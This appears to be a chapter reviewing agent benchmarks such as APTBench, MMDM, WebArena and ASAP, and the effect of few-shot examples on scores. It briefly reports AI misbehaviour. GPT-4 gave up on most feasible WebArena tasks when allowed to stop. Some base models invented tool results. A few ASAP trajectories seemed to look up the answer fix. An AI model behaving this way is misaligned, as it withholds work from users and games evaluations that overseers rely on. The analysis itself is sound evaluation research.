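| Bug fixing: write the next command | Exact match | 241 | Near 0 | 0.0 | 30.3 |
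| Bug fixing: find the faulty code | Choice of 4 | 283 | 25 | 22.3 | 33.6 |
| Bug fixing: choose the patch | Choice | 232 | Not stated | 24.1 | 66.0 |
| Bug fixing: choose the test | Choice | 1,060 | Not stated | 21.4 | 29.2 |
| Research: choose the next step | Choice of 6 | 1,031 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 86.6 |
| Research: write the short answer | Exact match | 350 | Near 0 | 24.5 | 45.3 |
| Research: choose the outline | Choice of 7 | 298 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 88.3 |
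| Research: choose the report | Choice of 4 | 214 | 25 | 27.3 | 94.6 |
| Research: choose the supported statements | 1 to 3 of 6 | 362 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 54.3 |

The chance level for supported statements assumes a guess among all 41 possible sets of one, two or three statements. Chance levels vary widely between tasks, so a score of 25% is far above chance on supported statements but no better than chance on faulty code.

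Nearly all the models seem to be guessing on the faulty-code task. With 283 four-option questions, guessing would score between about 20% and 30% 95% of the time, and 12 of the 14 models fall in that range. Seed-OSS-36B and Kimi K2 scored slightly above it, both at 33.6%. The low scores are probably due to how the options were made. The correct option is the stretch of code that the accepted fix changed, and the three wrong options overlap with it, so a model may know exactly where the bug is and still have to guess where the programmer's edit began and ended.

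The test-choosing task has the same problem on a larger scale. Qin and colleagues don't give the number of options, but the 14 scores average 26.0%, about what guessing among four options would produce. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 24.4%, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 25.2%. These 1,060 questions make up 28% of the software half of APTBench and are almost useless for judging which model is better.

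Patch choice does separate the models. Seven of them score about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, while DeepSeek-V3 scores 50.0% and Kimi K2 66.0%. However, the correct options are public fixes that the projects adopted, so a large model may recognise a patch from its training data, or notice that a person wrote it and language models wrote the others.

The installation-plan task separates them even more. Llama 3.2-3B scored 14.2% on it, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so these questions probably have more than four. With seven options, guessing would score 14.3% on average.

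Qin and colleagues concluded that agent abilities emerge once a model passes a certain size, because the software average jumps from 24.3% for Qwen3-1.7B to 38.8% for Qwen3-4B and then barely changes for the larger Qwen3 models. But about 70% of the jump comes from the two installation tasks that use damaged plans as wrong options. Another explanation is that the 4B model is better at noticing when a plan is missing a step, whether or not it understands the repository. An evaluator could check this by hiding the repository and asking the model to choose from the plans alone, but Qin and colleagues don't report doing so.

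The oddest result is GLM-4.5's 0.00% on predicting the next command in bug fixing, which almost certainly comes from a fault in the evaluation. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97%, and a model with a true success rate of 27% would get all 241 questions wrong with a probability of about $10^{-33}$. GLM-4.5 also had the best score of all 14 models on installation commands, so it can write commands in the required format.

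The paper gives no cause. According to the instructions published with the code (Tencent Youtu Research, *APTBench*, 2025), the four largest models ran on the serving program SGLang and the others on another, vLLM. The difference in serving programs alone can't be the reason, because the other three SGLang models scored between 28.6% and 30.3% on the same task.

A setting specific to GLM-4.5 seems more likely. These prompts are between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens long, and Qin and colleagues shorten prompts that exceed a model's limit "from the head and tail part". If that means cutting off the end, the prompt loses the line that asks for the next command. GLM-4.5 also scored six points below its sibling model on the planning questions from the same kind of long trajectory, but with 243 questions that gap could be chance. This explanation is a guess, and checking the raw outputs would confirm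 it or rule it out.

The zero lowers GLM-4.5's software average to 40.3%, below its sibling's 41.9%. With the sibling's corresponding score in place of the zero, GLM-4.5 would average 43.6% and rank higher. Qin and colleagues use these averages to argue that APTBench predicts performance on real agent tasks.

### More options and more than one right answer

Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) kept the multiple-choice format but allowed between 2 and 1,024 options per question and, for some questions, several right answers. Their test, Massive Multitask Decision Making (MMDM), appeared in November 2026 and has 5,448 questions. It evaluates "decision models", which return a probability for every option in one step without writing any reasoning.

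For a question with one right answer, that option must get the highest probability. For a question with a set $G$ of right answers, every member must rank above every wrong option:

$$\min_{j \in G} p_j > \max_{j \notin G} p_j.$$

A random ranking of $K$ options succeeds with probability $1/\binom{K}{|G|}$, where $G$ is the set of correct options. If two of eight tools would work, the probability is 1 in 28. On average, a random ranking succeeds on 25.35% of the 4,112 questions with one correct answer and 3.28% of the 633 with several. Another 703 questions require a probability distribution as the answer, for example over the points on a grading scale.

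The tool questions are closest to agent work. For 239 of them, Shen and colleagues took recorded conversations between users and tool-using agents, cut each one just before the agent acted, and asked which tool or skill should come next. A language model reviewed every option twice, with the labels hidden and the order changed, and they kept a question only if both reviews found the same complete set of valid tools. This addresses the problem of "wrong" options that would also work. Shen and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer from the options alone.

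The best of 28 models, WeMM-JEV 27B, got 76.0% of the single-answer questions right and 36.8% of the multiple-answer ones. The lower score is less of a problem for agents than it looks, because more than half of the multiple-answer questions are logic puzzles about reports that refer to one another. WeMM-JEV solved only 21% of those, but 91% of the questions with several valid tools or skills. An agent also needs only one valid tool at a time, so it doesn't have to rank every valid tool above every invalid one.

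The models are much worse at ordering operations than at choosing a tool or skill. In the workflow questions, where each option is a complete sequence of up to seven operations, the highest single-answer score was 65.8%, compared with 94.2% for tool or skill choice. In one question, a document needs an approval that matches its final version, but Perplexity's Decider-V1.2 chose a sequence that edits the document after getting the approval.

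Most of the models accept only about 255 options per request, not 1,024, so the evaluator splits longer lists into groups and sends the winner of each group to another round. Only 94 questions have more than 255 options. Long lists are still hard. The gap between two commercial models, Jev 1.14.0 and Microsoft Decision-1, was about seven points on questions with two to four options and more than 37 points on questions with at least 129.

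Choosing a tool also doesn't show that the model can use it. The options give tool names and descriptions, the model never has to fill in a file name or a date, and MMDM doesn't execute anything.

### Checking the final state

Hu and colleagues describe how tests of tool use have generally moved from checking whether a call is correct to checking whether the task succeeded. WebArena is an early example. For it, Zhou and colleagues built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management system, along with a map and an encyclopedia. These sites run on the evaluator's own machines, and a script resets them to the same starting state. The 812 tasks are ordinary requests, such as finding the last time the user bought shampoo.

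WebArena scores a text answer by checking, depending on the task, whether it equals the reference, contains it, or means the same thing in GPT-4's judgement. For tasks that change something on the site, a short program retrieves the relevant content through a database query, the site's API or the page, and checks it for required text.

One task is to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York. The check finds the newest post and tests whether its address contains the New York forum and its body contains the words "a car in NYC". The agent can use any sequence of clicks. The check would wrongly pass a post that read "Nobody needs a car in NYC" and wrongly fail one that asked "Do I need a car in New York City?" It also examines only the newest post, so an agent that deleted somebody's post on the way would still succeed.

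Some of these checks again use exact match. For the task of opening the merge requests assigned to the user, the final web address must equal the reference address. An address with one extra parameter would fail even if the page showed the same list.

In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170. Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the right response is to report this. The published success rates imply that there are 36 such tasks, so an agent that declared every task impossible would score 4.4%, close to the 5.05% that Google's text-bison-001 scored.

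GPT-4 also gave up too often. When the prompt told it to stop if a task seemed impossible, it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and completed 11.70% of all tasks. Without that instruction, it completed 14.41%.

A final-state check produces one verdict for a whole trajectory. If the agent fails, the evaluator doesn't learn which action caused the failure, and a very weak model fails everything.

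### Scoring one decisive action

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) combines several of these methods to get around that problem. Base models almost never finish a full coding task because they can't operate the software that surrounds it. The method therefore replays another model's successful trajectory and runs the task's own tests after every step that changes the code to find the decisive edit. The evaluator then scores the base model at that point in three ways.

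The multiple-choice version offers the successful edit alongside edits that failed the tests. These make better wrong options than edits produced by asking a language model to damage the successful one, because they are known not to solve the task. In the execution version, the base model writes $k$ continuations from the same point, and running the tests on each gives a Pass@k score.

The third version doesn't generate anything. It measures how probable the model finds the successful edit, in bits per byte:

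$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log_2 P(t_j \mid \text{context}, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}),$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the action and $B$ is its length in bytes. Lower is better. The command `pip install requests` is 20 bytes long, so a model that gives it a probability of 1 in 32, or five bits, scores 0.25. Unlike exact match, this measure can register small improvements in a model that still gets every answer wrong. It has the same bias towards one wording, however, since any probability that the model puts on `python -m pip install requests` counts against it. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) applies the measure to whole agent trajectories that the model hasn't seen, as a way to follow progress during pretraining.

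These methods score single actions or a short continuation. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) instead has a base model complete the whole task after seeing only the first steps of another model's trajectory.

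## In-context examples that show how to act

An MMLU example only needs to show that the answer is a letter. An example for an agent has to show what the model can see, which actions it can take, and how to write an action that a program can run. Evaluators can do this in three main ways: put complete solved items in the prompt, as MMLU does; show a few sample steps from other tasks; or begin the tested task with another model's first steps and let the model under test finish it. The third method may help the model solve the task as well as show it the format.

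### What an action example contains

Here is an MMLU-style example with a made-up question:

```
Which gas do plants absorb during photosynthesis?
(A) Oxygen (B) Nitrogen (C) Carbon dioxide (D) Helium
Answer: C
```

And here is a made-up example of an action:

```
Task: Find out which Python version the project in /work/app needs.
Tools: bash (runs a shell command), submit (ends the task)
Steps so far:
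  ls /work/app
  README.md  pyproject.toml  src  tests
Thinking: Projects usually list the version in pyproject.toml.
Next action:
<bash>grep requires-python /work/app/pyproject.toml</bash>
```

| Part | MMLU example | Action example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The question | The task, the earlier command and its output |
| Available actions | Four options | Two tools |
| Reasoning | None | One sentence |
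| Output format | A letter after "Answer:" | A command between two tags |

The command only makes sense given the state. Without the directory listing, the example would show a model searching a file without evidence that the file exists. The list of tools helps less than MMLU's options do, because the options include the correct answer, while a model given `bash` still has to work out the command.

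The tags mark where the command begins and ends, so the parser can find it and the scaffold can stop the model after it, which is needed because base models are bad at stopping. *Before They Can Solve* gives base models long agent transcripts that end with a label announcing a tool call. One model still continued in prose 47.9% of the time, and 56% of those continuations made up a tool result or a message from the user.

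A simple fix is to add the opening characters of the command format after the label, so the model's first token is already inside a command. In a small test on eight tasks, with 48 outputs per setting, this raised the share of outputs with a readable action from 27% to 50%. MMLU prompts end in "Answer:" for much the same reason, and APTBench's command questions end with the opening line of a code block.

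Examples can show reasoning before each action, but this doesn't help every model. Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on WebArena's 812 tasks using examples with and without reasoning. When the prompt told the model to stop at impossible tasks, GPT-3.5 completed 71 tasks with reasoning (8.75%) and 52 without (6.41%). Seven of the 19 extra tasks were impossible ones, which the model only had to report as impossible. For base models, *Before They Can Solve* tried generating a short plan before each action, and the share of readable actions fell from 56% to 38%. The models often continued writing the plan instead of acting.

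### Solved items and sample steps

APTBench stays closest to MMLU. Most of its prompts contain three complete solved items, and those for choosing a finished report contain two. The solved items for writing the next installation command leave out what the earlier commands printed, so a model can't tell whether any of them failed.

Each bug-fixing item in APTBench lists the tools (a terminal, a file editor and a submit command) and gives the whole trajectory so far, including the environment's responses. Every research question about the next step repeats the same description of three web tools, so a three-shot prompt contains it four times.

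Solved items are only useful if their answers are right. *Before They Can Solve* reports an automated audit of 1,682 APTBench multiple-choice questions, which found that the marked answer was not uniquely correct in 43.2% of them. Among questions about installation errors, 90.5% had this problem. In one question, two options had identical text but only one counted as correct. If the solved items in APTBench's prompts come from the same source as the audited questions, some of them probably show a wrong answer.

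Zhou and colleagues used two examples for every WebArena task. A long message at the start of the prompt describes the twelve available actions and the rules for using them, so the examples don't need to list them. Each example gives the elements on a web page with their ID numbers, the page's address, the user's objective and the previous action, followed by a reply.

In one example, the objective is to find the price of a fax machine, the price is on the page, and the reply is `stop [$279.49]`. In the other, the objective is to show restaurants near a place, and the reply types a query into a map's search box. The reasoning version puts a few sentences before the action and introduces the action with "In summary, the next action I will perform is", which makes it easy for a parser to find.

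These examples teach the format well, but they show very little about carrying out a task. Each covers a single step and gives "None" as the previous action. Neither shows a click, a recovery from an error or a decision that a task is impossible.

Zhou and colleagues found that their GPT-4 agent often ignored its previous action. On one task, it repeatedly typed "DMV area" into the same search box until it ran out of steps. They suspect the cause is training on conversations, where small details of the input matter less. The in-context examples may have contributed, since neither shows a model using its previous action, but the results can't separate the two explanations.

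### ASAP: continuing a log

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, published in October 2026, introduced ASAP, a method for running base models on complete agent tasks. ASAP turns the task into a log and has the model continue it by writing the next entry. It uses no system prompt and no chat template (the fixed markers that separate speakers in a post-trained model's conversations).

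The log uses Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, for the model's thoughts. It uses XML tags, which mark the beginning and end of a piece of text, for commands and their output. A made-up log looks like this:

```
  ## Thinking
  The dates come out wrong, so I need to find the date parser.

  <bash>
  grep -rn "def parse_date" src/
  </bash>

  <observation>
  src/utils/dates.py:14:def parse_date(text):
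  </observation>

  ## Thinking
```

The main test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported on GitHub. The model has to change a project's code so that the task's tests pass. For each task, ASAP works as follows:

1. Choose at random one trajectory that an instruction-tuned model produced on the same task. The pool comes from Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7.
2. Put the first three steps of that trajectory into the log. These steps are the reference prefix, and every base model gets the same ones.
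3. Have the base model continue from the last "Thinking" heading. It writes a thought and a command in one go, up to 2,048 tokens, and the scaffold stops it at the closing tag.
4. Execute the command, add its output to the log as an observation, and return to step 3.
5. End the run when the model submits its work, reaches 30 steps or gets stuck in a loop.
6. Run the task's tests on the edited code.

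The scaffold also gives at most one hint per run for each of two mistakes. If the model submits before editing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and adds a hint that at least one file needs an edit. It accepts a second empty submission, which counts as a failure. If the model repeats an action without making progress, the scaffold skips the action and adds a hint to try something else. If the model starts repeating itself again, the run ends.

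The hints don't prevent most of the problems. In 300 runs on 100 tasks, MiMo-V2.5, a base model from Xiaomi, made no edit in 101 runs, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made none in 73. Repetition ended 24 of MiMo's runs and nine of Qwen's. ASAP's ablation tests, which change one part of the method at a time, cover the log format and the reference prefix but not the hints, so it is unclear how much the hints affect the score.

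Giving all models the same hints makes the comparison fairer. In WebArena, Zhou and colleagues ended a run after three invalid actions in a row, but allowed Google's text-bison-001 ten retries to produce a valid action.

### The format test

To choose the log format, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* compared four formats on 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks, with three runs per task. JSON is a strict data notation that many software tools take as input. Pass@1 is the share of the 300 runs that succeeded, and Pass@3 is the share of tasks the model solved at least once.

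| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B Pass@1 (%) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B Pass@3 (%) | MiMo-V2.5 Pass@1 (%) | MiMo-V2.5 Pass@3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33 | 13.00 | 14.67 | 30.00 |
| Markdown | 21.67 | 35.00 | 30.67 | 47.00 |
| XML | 27.00 | 38.00 | 38.00 | 52.00 |
| Markdown and XML | 33.00 | 50.00 | 42.00 | 59.00 |

The format alone changed Qwen's Pass@1 by a factor of more than seven. MiMo did better than Qwen in every format, succeeding more than three times as often in JSON but only about a quarter more often in the combined format.

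JSON is probably hard for base models because it has strict rules about punctuation. For example, take the command `grep -n "def save" models.py`. Between XML tags, the model can write it exactly as it would in a shell. In JSON, the command has to go inside quotation marks, so each quotation mark in the command needs a backslash:

```
{"command": "grep -n \"def save\" models.py"}
```

An edit to a source file can contain dozens of quotation marks and line breaks, and one missing backslash makes the whole action unreadable.

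Qwen's successes support this. It succeeded in 13 runs with JSON, each on a different task, and in 99 runs with the combined format, across 50 tasks. We would expect the JSON successes to be scattered like this if formatting errors spoiled most runs more or less at random. If JSON had only put the harder tasks out of reach, Qwen should have solved some easy tasks two or three times.

The advantage of the combined format over XML alone is less certain. Both models succeeded more often with the combined format, but the gains were small (18 more successes in 300 runs for Qwen and 12 for MiMo), and there were only 100 tasks.

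An example in the prompt doesn't fix a bad format. The scores for the combined format match those in ASAP's test of three-step prefixes, so the format test presumably used three reference steps throughout. If so, Qwen had three steps of correct JSON to copy and still failed in more than 95% of its runs.

### How much the reference steps help

The same 100 tasks served for a test of prefix length, again with three runs per task:

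| Reference steps | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B Pass@1 (%) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B Pass@3 (%) | MiMo-V2.5 Pass@1 (%) | MiMo-V2.5 Pass@3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 41.00 | 28.00 | 46.00 |
| 1 | 27.67 | 43.00 | 32.00 | 53.00 |
| 3 | 33.00 | 50.00 | 42.00 | 59.00 |

Three reference steps added 9 points to Qwen's Pass@1 and 14 to MiMo's. The difference between JSON and the combined format was larger, at about 29 points for Qwen and 27 for MiMo.

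The models in ASAP did surprisingly well without reference steps. When *Before They Can Solve* ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified from the task description alone, five solved nothing, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose post-trained version solves 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 20.2%, close to its 24% in ASAP without a prefix.

*Before They Can Solve* suggests that Qwen was already familiar with text that looks like an agent's log, and the same may be true of MiMo. If so, ASAP tested prefixes on two models that need them less than most do. A base model that can't get started on its own might gain much more from three reference steps.

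The prefix also widened MiMo's lead over Qwen in Pass@1, from 4 points with no reference steps to 9 points with three. One possible reason is that MiMo tends to get stuck exploring a project and never starts editing, so a prefix that does some of the exploring could help it more than it helps Qwen. This is a guess, and with 100 tasks the change in the gap could also be partly chance.

To test whether the source of the prefixes matters, GLM-5.3-Flash was used to write new three-step prefixes for the same 100 tasks. Pass@1 rose from 33.00% to 34.00% for Qwen and from 42.00% to 44.33% for MiMo, while Pass@3 fell by two points for Qwen and three for MiMo. MiMo still scored higher on both measures, so its lead doesn't seem to depend on one favorable set of prefixes.

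### When the example comes from the tested task

Hendrycks and colleagues took MMLU's examples from a separate set of questions. A solved question about Mercury shows how to answer but gives no clue whether Sirius is a star. ASAP's reference steps come from the tested task itself, so they can contain clues.

Suppose the task is to fix a program that prints dates one day early. A strong model's first three steps might be to list the project's files, search for "timezone" and open `src/utils/dates.py`. These steps don't contain the fix, but they show the base model which file a much stronger model chose to open, and finding the right file can be a large part of fixing a bug.

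*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* acknowledges that the prefix may give some guidance on the task. The evaluators verified that the prefixes don't contain the reference fix or directly reveal the solution. They stopped at three steps because some longer prefixes exposed parts of the fix. They also gave every model the same prefix for a given task, so that no model got a better clue than another. Each observation in the prefix is cut to 3,000 characters, which limits how much of a source file it can show.

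The second set of prefixes doesn't show whether the gain comes from the format or from clues about the bug, because those steps came from the same tasks. If two strong models both open the right file early on, the scores will be similar even if most of the benefit comes from that clue. ASAP's published tests don't include a three-step prefix from a different task, which would show the format without giving any information about the bug. If that prefix raised the scores as much as ASAP's does, the gain would come from the format.

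Without a prefix, Qwen scores 24% and MiMo 28%, so clues in the reference steps can account for at most 9 of Qwen's 33 points and 14 of MiMo's 42. This makes ASAP's scores usable as a measure of base models, but they are not directly comparable with the scores of post-trained models that start from scratch.

A solution can leak through a prefix, but a model with internet access could also look up the fix, since SWE-bench tasks come from public projects. A search of 24,000 ASAP trajectories from six base models found 17 (0.07%) that seemed to try this.

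*Before They Can Solve* gives away much more of the task than ASAP does, because its prefix deliberately stops just before the decisive edit. The prompt ends with a line saying that the investigation is over and asking for an edit, and the base model then has three steps to finish. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved nothing from the task description alone, solved 68.4% of 98 SWE-bench Verified tasks in at least one of eight attempts. Part of the improvement comes from the eight attempts, the added instruction and the opened command format. The score mainly measures whether a model can write a fix once someone else has found the problem, while ASAP leaves most of the search to the base model.

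A whole trajectory from a different task can also work as an example, at least for post-trained models. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on AppWorld, where tasks are errands in simulated apps, such as sending emails and making payments. Adding one solved trajectory from the most similar training task raised the success rate by 29 points over a prompt with no example. This design avoids clues from the tested task, but it needs a supply of solved tasks.

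To get a supply of examples, Gupta and colleagues had an agent attempt the training tasks and used a program to check the results. The solved tasks then served as examples when the agent retried the others. This produced solutions for more than 95% of the training tasks without anybody writing them by hand.

### The cost of long examples

Five MMLU examples usually fit on a page or two. A single agent trajectory can be much longer, and the scaffold normally sends it to the model again at every step. If an example has 5,000 tokens and the agent takes 20 steps, the example adds 100,000 input tokens. Gupta and colleagues measured an increase of about this size for each extra trajectory in AppWorld.

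Showing short snippets instead of more trajectories reduced the cost. After each step, the program takes the agent's latest thought, searches the solved trajectories for a similar one and adds the steps around it to the end of the prompt. The snippet stays for only one step and adds almost nothing to the cost. Its position close to where the model has to act also helps, because language models tend to give more weight to recent text. Combining a full trajectory with snippets gave the best results.

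Long examples can also take up space needed for the text they are meant to help with. When Qin and colleagues shorten an APTBench prompt that is too long for a model, cutting from the start removes part of the first solved item. Models with different length limits may then receive different examples, so a model may score low because it had less room for the prompt.

*Before They Can Solve* instead drops any prefix that is too long for a model and compares models only on the tasks that remain for all of them. This is fairer, but it changes what the test covers, because the longest prefixes come from the tasks that needed the most exploration.

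Prefixes from the tested task also take time to set up. The files have to match the log, or the model will read about edits that aren't in the files. *Before They Can Solve* re-executes the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the project and stops with an error if a command differs from the recording. In one measurement of 352 runs, this took 48% of the total running time. Saving a copy of the files and the log at the end of the prefix cut the setup time by 96% in a test on ten prefixes. Some recorded commands leave a program running in the background, which the saved copy doesn't preserve, so the commands in those prefixes still have to be re-executed.

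## How the choice, order and number of examples change scores

An evaluator who puts solved examples in a prompt has to decide which examples to use, what order to put them in, how many to include, and what wording and layout to put around them. Each decision can change a model's score even when the model and the test questions stay the same. This table gives a made-up change of each kind to a two-shot MMLU prompt:

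| Decision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples | Questions about Mercury and gravity | Questions about comets and tides |
| Order | The example with answer B, then the one with answer C | The same two examples, with C first |
| Number | Two | Five |
| Wording and layout | "Answer: B" | "ANSWER – (B)" |

The MMLU protocol gives every model the same five examples from the question's subject, in the same order and layout. This makes scores repeatable, but a fixed set can still suit one model better than another. Five examples also can't show each of the four answer letters equally often.

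### Early findings

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found that changing only the order of the examples could move GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2022) found that the same examples could bring a model close to the best published results in one order and close to random guessing in another. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) summarises both papers.

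Lu and colleagues proposed searching for better example orders, and Zhao and colleagues proposed correcting the model's bias toward certain labels. Their method, calibration, measures which labels the model favours when given an input with no content, such as "N/A", and adjusts its real predictions accordingly.

Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested both remedies on a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They drew 30 random sets of four examples for each of four classification tasks and took the most probable label as the answer, much as letter scoring does. Accuracy with the best and worst sets differed by more than 30 points on every task. On TREC, where the model sorts questions into six types, the worst set gave 10.0% accuracy, below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

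They then tried all 24 orders of each set and kept the one that did best on 100 validation items. This raised accuracy by about eight points on average. But on AG News, the news-sorting task that Dwivedi and Soni later used, scores with the best orders still ranged from 32.7% to 79.6%, so some sets were poor in every order. Calibration didn't narrow the range either (26.1% to 79.5%).

Calibration worked better on Babbage, a small version of GPT-3. It raised average accuracy on AG News from 68.0% to 78.1% and cut the standard deviation across five example sets from 14.0 points to 6.1. These models are very weak by current standards, and newer models' scores vary less.

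### Ten example sets in ten orders

Li and colleagues measured the effects of choice and order separately on 15 newer models. Fourteen were open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-5 Nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The tasks included five with a fixed set of answers, among them MMLU, and two in which the model writes out the solution to a maths problem: GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). For each model and task, the experiment ran as follows:

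1. Draw ten sets of examples. A set has eight examples for most tasks and up to 28 for tasks with many categories.
2. Put each set in a default order, which is alphabetical and, for classification, grouped by label.
3. Draw ten random rearrangements, such as "move the fifth example to the front", and apply each one to every set.
4. Run the resulting 100 prompts on the same 500 test questions.

Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$. Li and colleagues then calculated two averages:

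$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}(a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,10})$$

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}(a_{1,j}, \dots, a_{10,j})$$

Here is a smaller made-up case, with accuracies in percent:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Set 2 | 63 | 65 | 67 |
| Set 3 | 66 | 68 | 70 |

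The scores in each row have a standard deviation of 2 points, so the order sensitivity is 2 points. The scores in each column have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the selection sensitivity is 3 points, or 1.5 times the order sensitivity.

In the real experiment, selection sensitivity averaged 0.0225 and order sensitivity 0.0197, or about 2.3 and 2.0 percentage points. These are the results by task, in points:

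| Task | Answer | Order | Selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Label | 2.73 | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| DBPedia | Label | 2.68 | 3.08 | 1.15 |
| NYT Topics | Label | 2.29 | 2.23 | 0.97 |
| NYT Locations | Label | 1.89 | 2.16 | 1.14 |
| MMLU | Letter | 1.72 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| GSM8K | Written solution | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.58 |
| MATH | Written solution | 1.68 | 2.23 | 1.33 |

With a standard deviation of 1.72 points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about five points apart.

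The MMLU row depends heavily on one model, Gemma-3-27B, which had an order sensitivity of 5.3 points and a selection sensitivity of 9.3. Both were below one point on AG News. Some example sets may have led it to answer in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, but this is a guess. The other 14 models average 1.1 points for order and 1.3 for selection. With Gemma-3-27B included, the paper's model-by-model figures average 1.4 and 1.8, which doesn't quite match the published row.

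The experiment also departed from the standard MMLU prompt by using the same eight examples, two for each answer letter, for all 500 questions, whatever their subject.

Li and colleagues conclude that order can matter as much as selection. The ratios are close to 1 for classification, but a ratio of 1 has another possible explanation. We can write each accuracy as a sum:

$$a_{i,j} = \mu + s_i + o_j + e_{i,j}$$

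Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is the effect of set $i$ in any order, $o_j$ is the effect of order $j$ for any set, and $e_{i,j}$ is the remaining effect specific to that prompt. The standard deviation along a row reflects $o$ and $e$, and the standard deviation down a column reflects $s$ and $e$. If any change to the prompt flips the answers to a few borderline questions more or less at random, then $s$ and $o$ are zero, both sensitivities equal the spread of $e$, and the ratio is exactly 1.

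Subtracting the squares of the two sensitivities removes $e$, since both contain it:

$$\sqrt{2.25^2 - 1.97^2} \approx 1.1.$$

Assuming no order is better than another for all sets of examples, the sets themselves differ by about 1.1 points. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over models and tasks. It suggests that most of the measured variation is specific to individual prompts, and that almost any change to the examples moves a score by about two points.

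When the model writes a solution, the selection of examples matters more relative to their order, mainly because order matters less. Selection sensitivity is about the same on the two maths tasks (2.2 points) as on the five other tasks (2.5 on average), but order sensitivity is lower on the maths tasks (1.5 points, against 2.3). Order probably matters less there because it affects which label the model saw most recently, and maths answers have no recurring labels to favour. Selection may still matter because the worked solutions differ in length, method and clarity from one set to the next.

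### Looking for a good order

Li and colleagues list MMLU-Pro among their tasks but don't report either sensitivity for it. They use it only in a second experiment, which searched for good example orders. They drew 128 random orders, picked the one with the highest accuracy on a development set of 1,000 questions, and ran it on the 500 test questions.

For the five models with MMLU-Pro results, accuracy averaged 24.0% across all orders and 25.2% with the order chosen by the search. That gain of about 1.2 points could change the ranking of two similar models if only one had its prompt tuned. The order that did best on the test questions gave 27.5%, but part of that lead is luck, because it was picked using the test results.

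Li and colleagues stress that on generation tasks the chosen order reaches over 95% of the best order's accuracy. This makes the benefit of choosing an order look larger than it is, because an average order can also come close to the best. On MMLU-Pro, the chosen order reached 91% and an average order reached 87%.

Good orders also don't carry over from one task to another. The order that worked best on GSM8K scored 14.5% on MATH, where an average order scored 14.8% and the best scored 18.8%. An "order" in this experiment is a rule about alphabetical positions, and there is no reason to expect that moving the alphabetically fifth example to the front would help with a different set of problems.

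### How many examples to use

Dwivedi and Soni, whose parser error came up earlier, varied the number of examples from zero to eight for five post-trained models. They used 200 AG News articles and greedy decoding. The table gives F1 scores with the corrected parser:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | **0.922** | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
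| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | **0.897** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | **0.866** | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | **0.877** | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | **0.907** | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.1 8B's score rose by 0.34 with one example, but nearly all of that gain disappeared with eight. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B did best with no examples. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini improved slightly, but neither gain was statistically significant (p = 0.23 and p = 0.12). Dwivedi and Soni estimate that reliably detecting a gain of 0.04 would take at least 700 articles.

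The study suggests that Llama 3.3 70B's score fell because one or two examples set the model reasoning about the examples, which made its answers longer and less accurate. But the study capped answers at 20 tokens, which left very little room for reasoning. Another possibility is that the model favours the categories it has just seen. The task has four categories, so a prompt with one, two or three examples leaves out at least one, and the model may do badly on those left out. This fits the low point at two examples, but it doesn't explain why the model was still well below its zero-shot score with eight.

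The paper attributes Llama 3.1 8B's sharp drop in score at eight examples to the longer prompt overwhelming the model. That is hard to believe, since AG News articles average about 38 words and eight of them are a tiny fraction of the text the model can accept.

The study used one set of examples for each count, so it can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of which ones were chosen. A difference of two or three points between three examples and five could easily come from the articles chosen. Even a large jump might, since Li and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 13 points across example sets for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on DBPedia.

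One reported effect size is also too large. Dwivedi and Soni give a Cohen's d of 10.98 for Llama 3.1 8B's improvement. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. For answers scored as right or wrong, a rise from about 53% to 87% gives a d of about 0.8.

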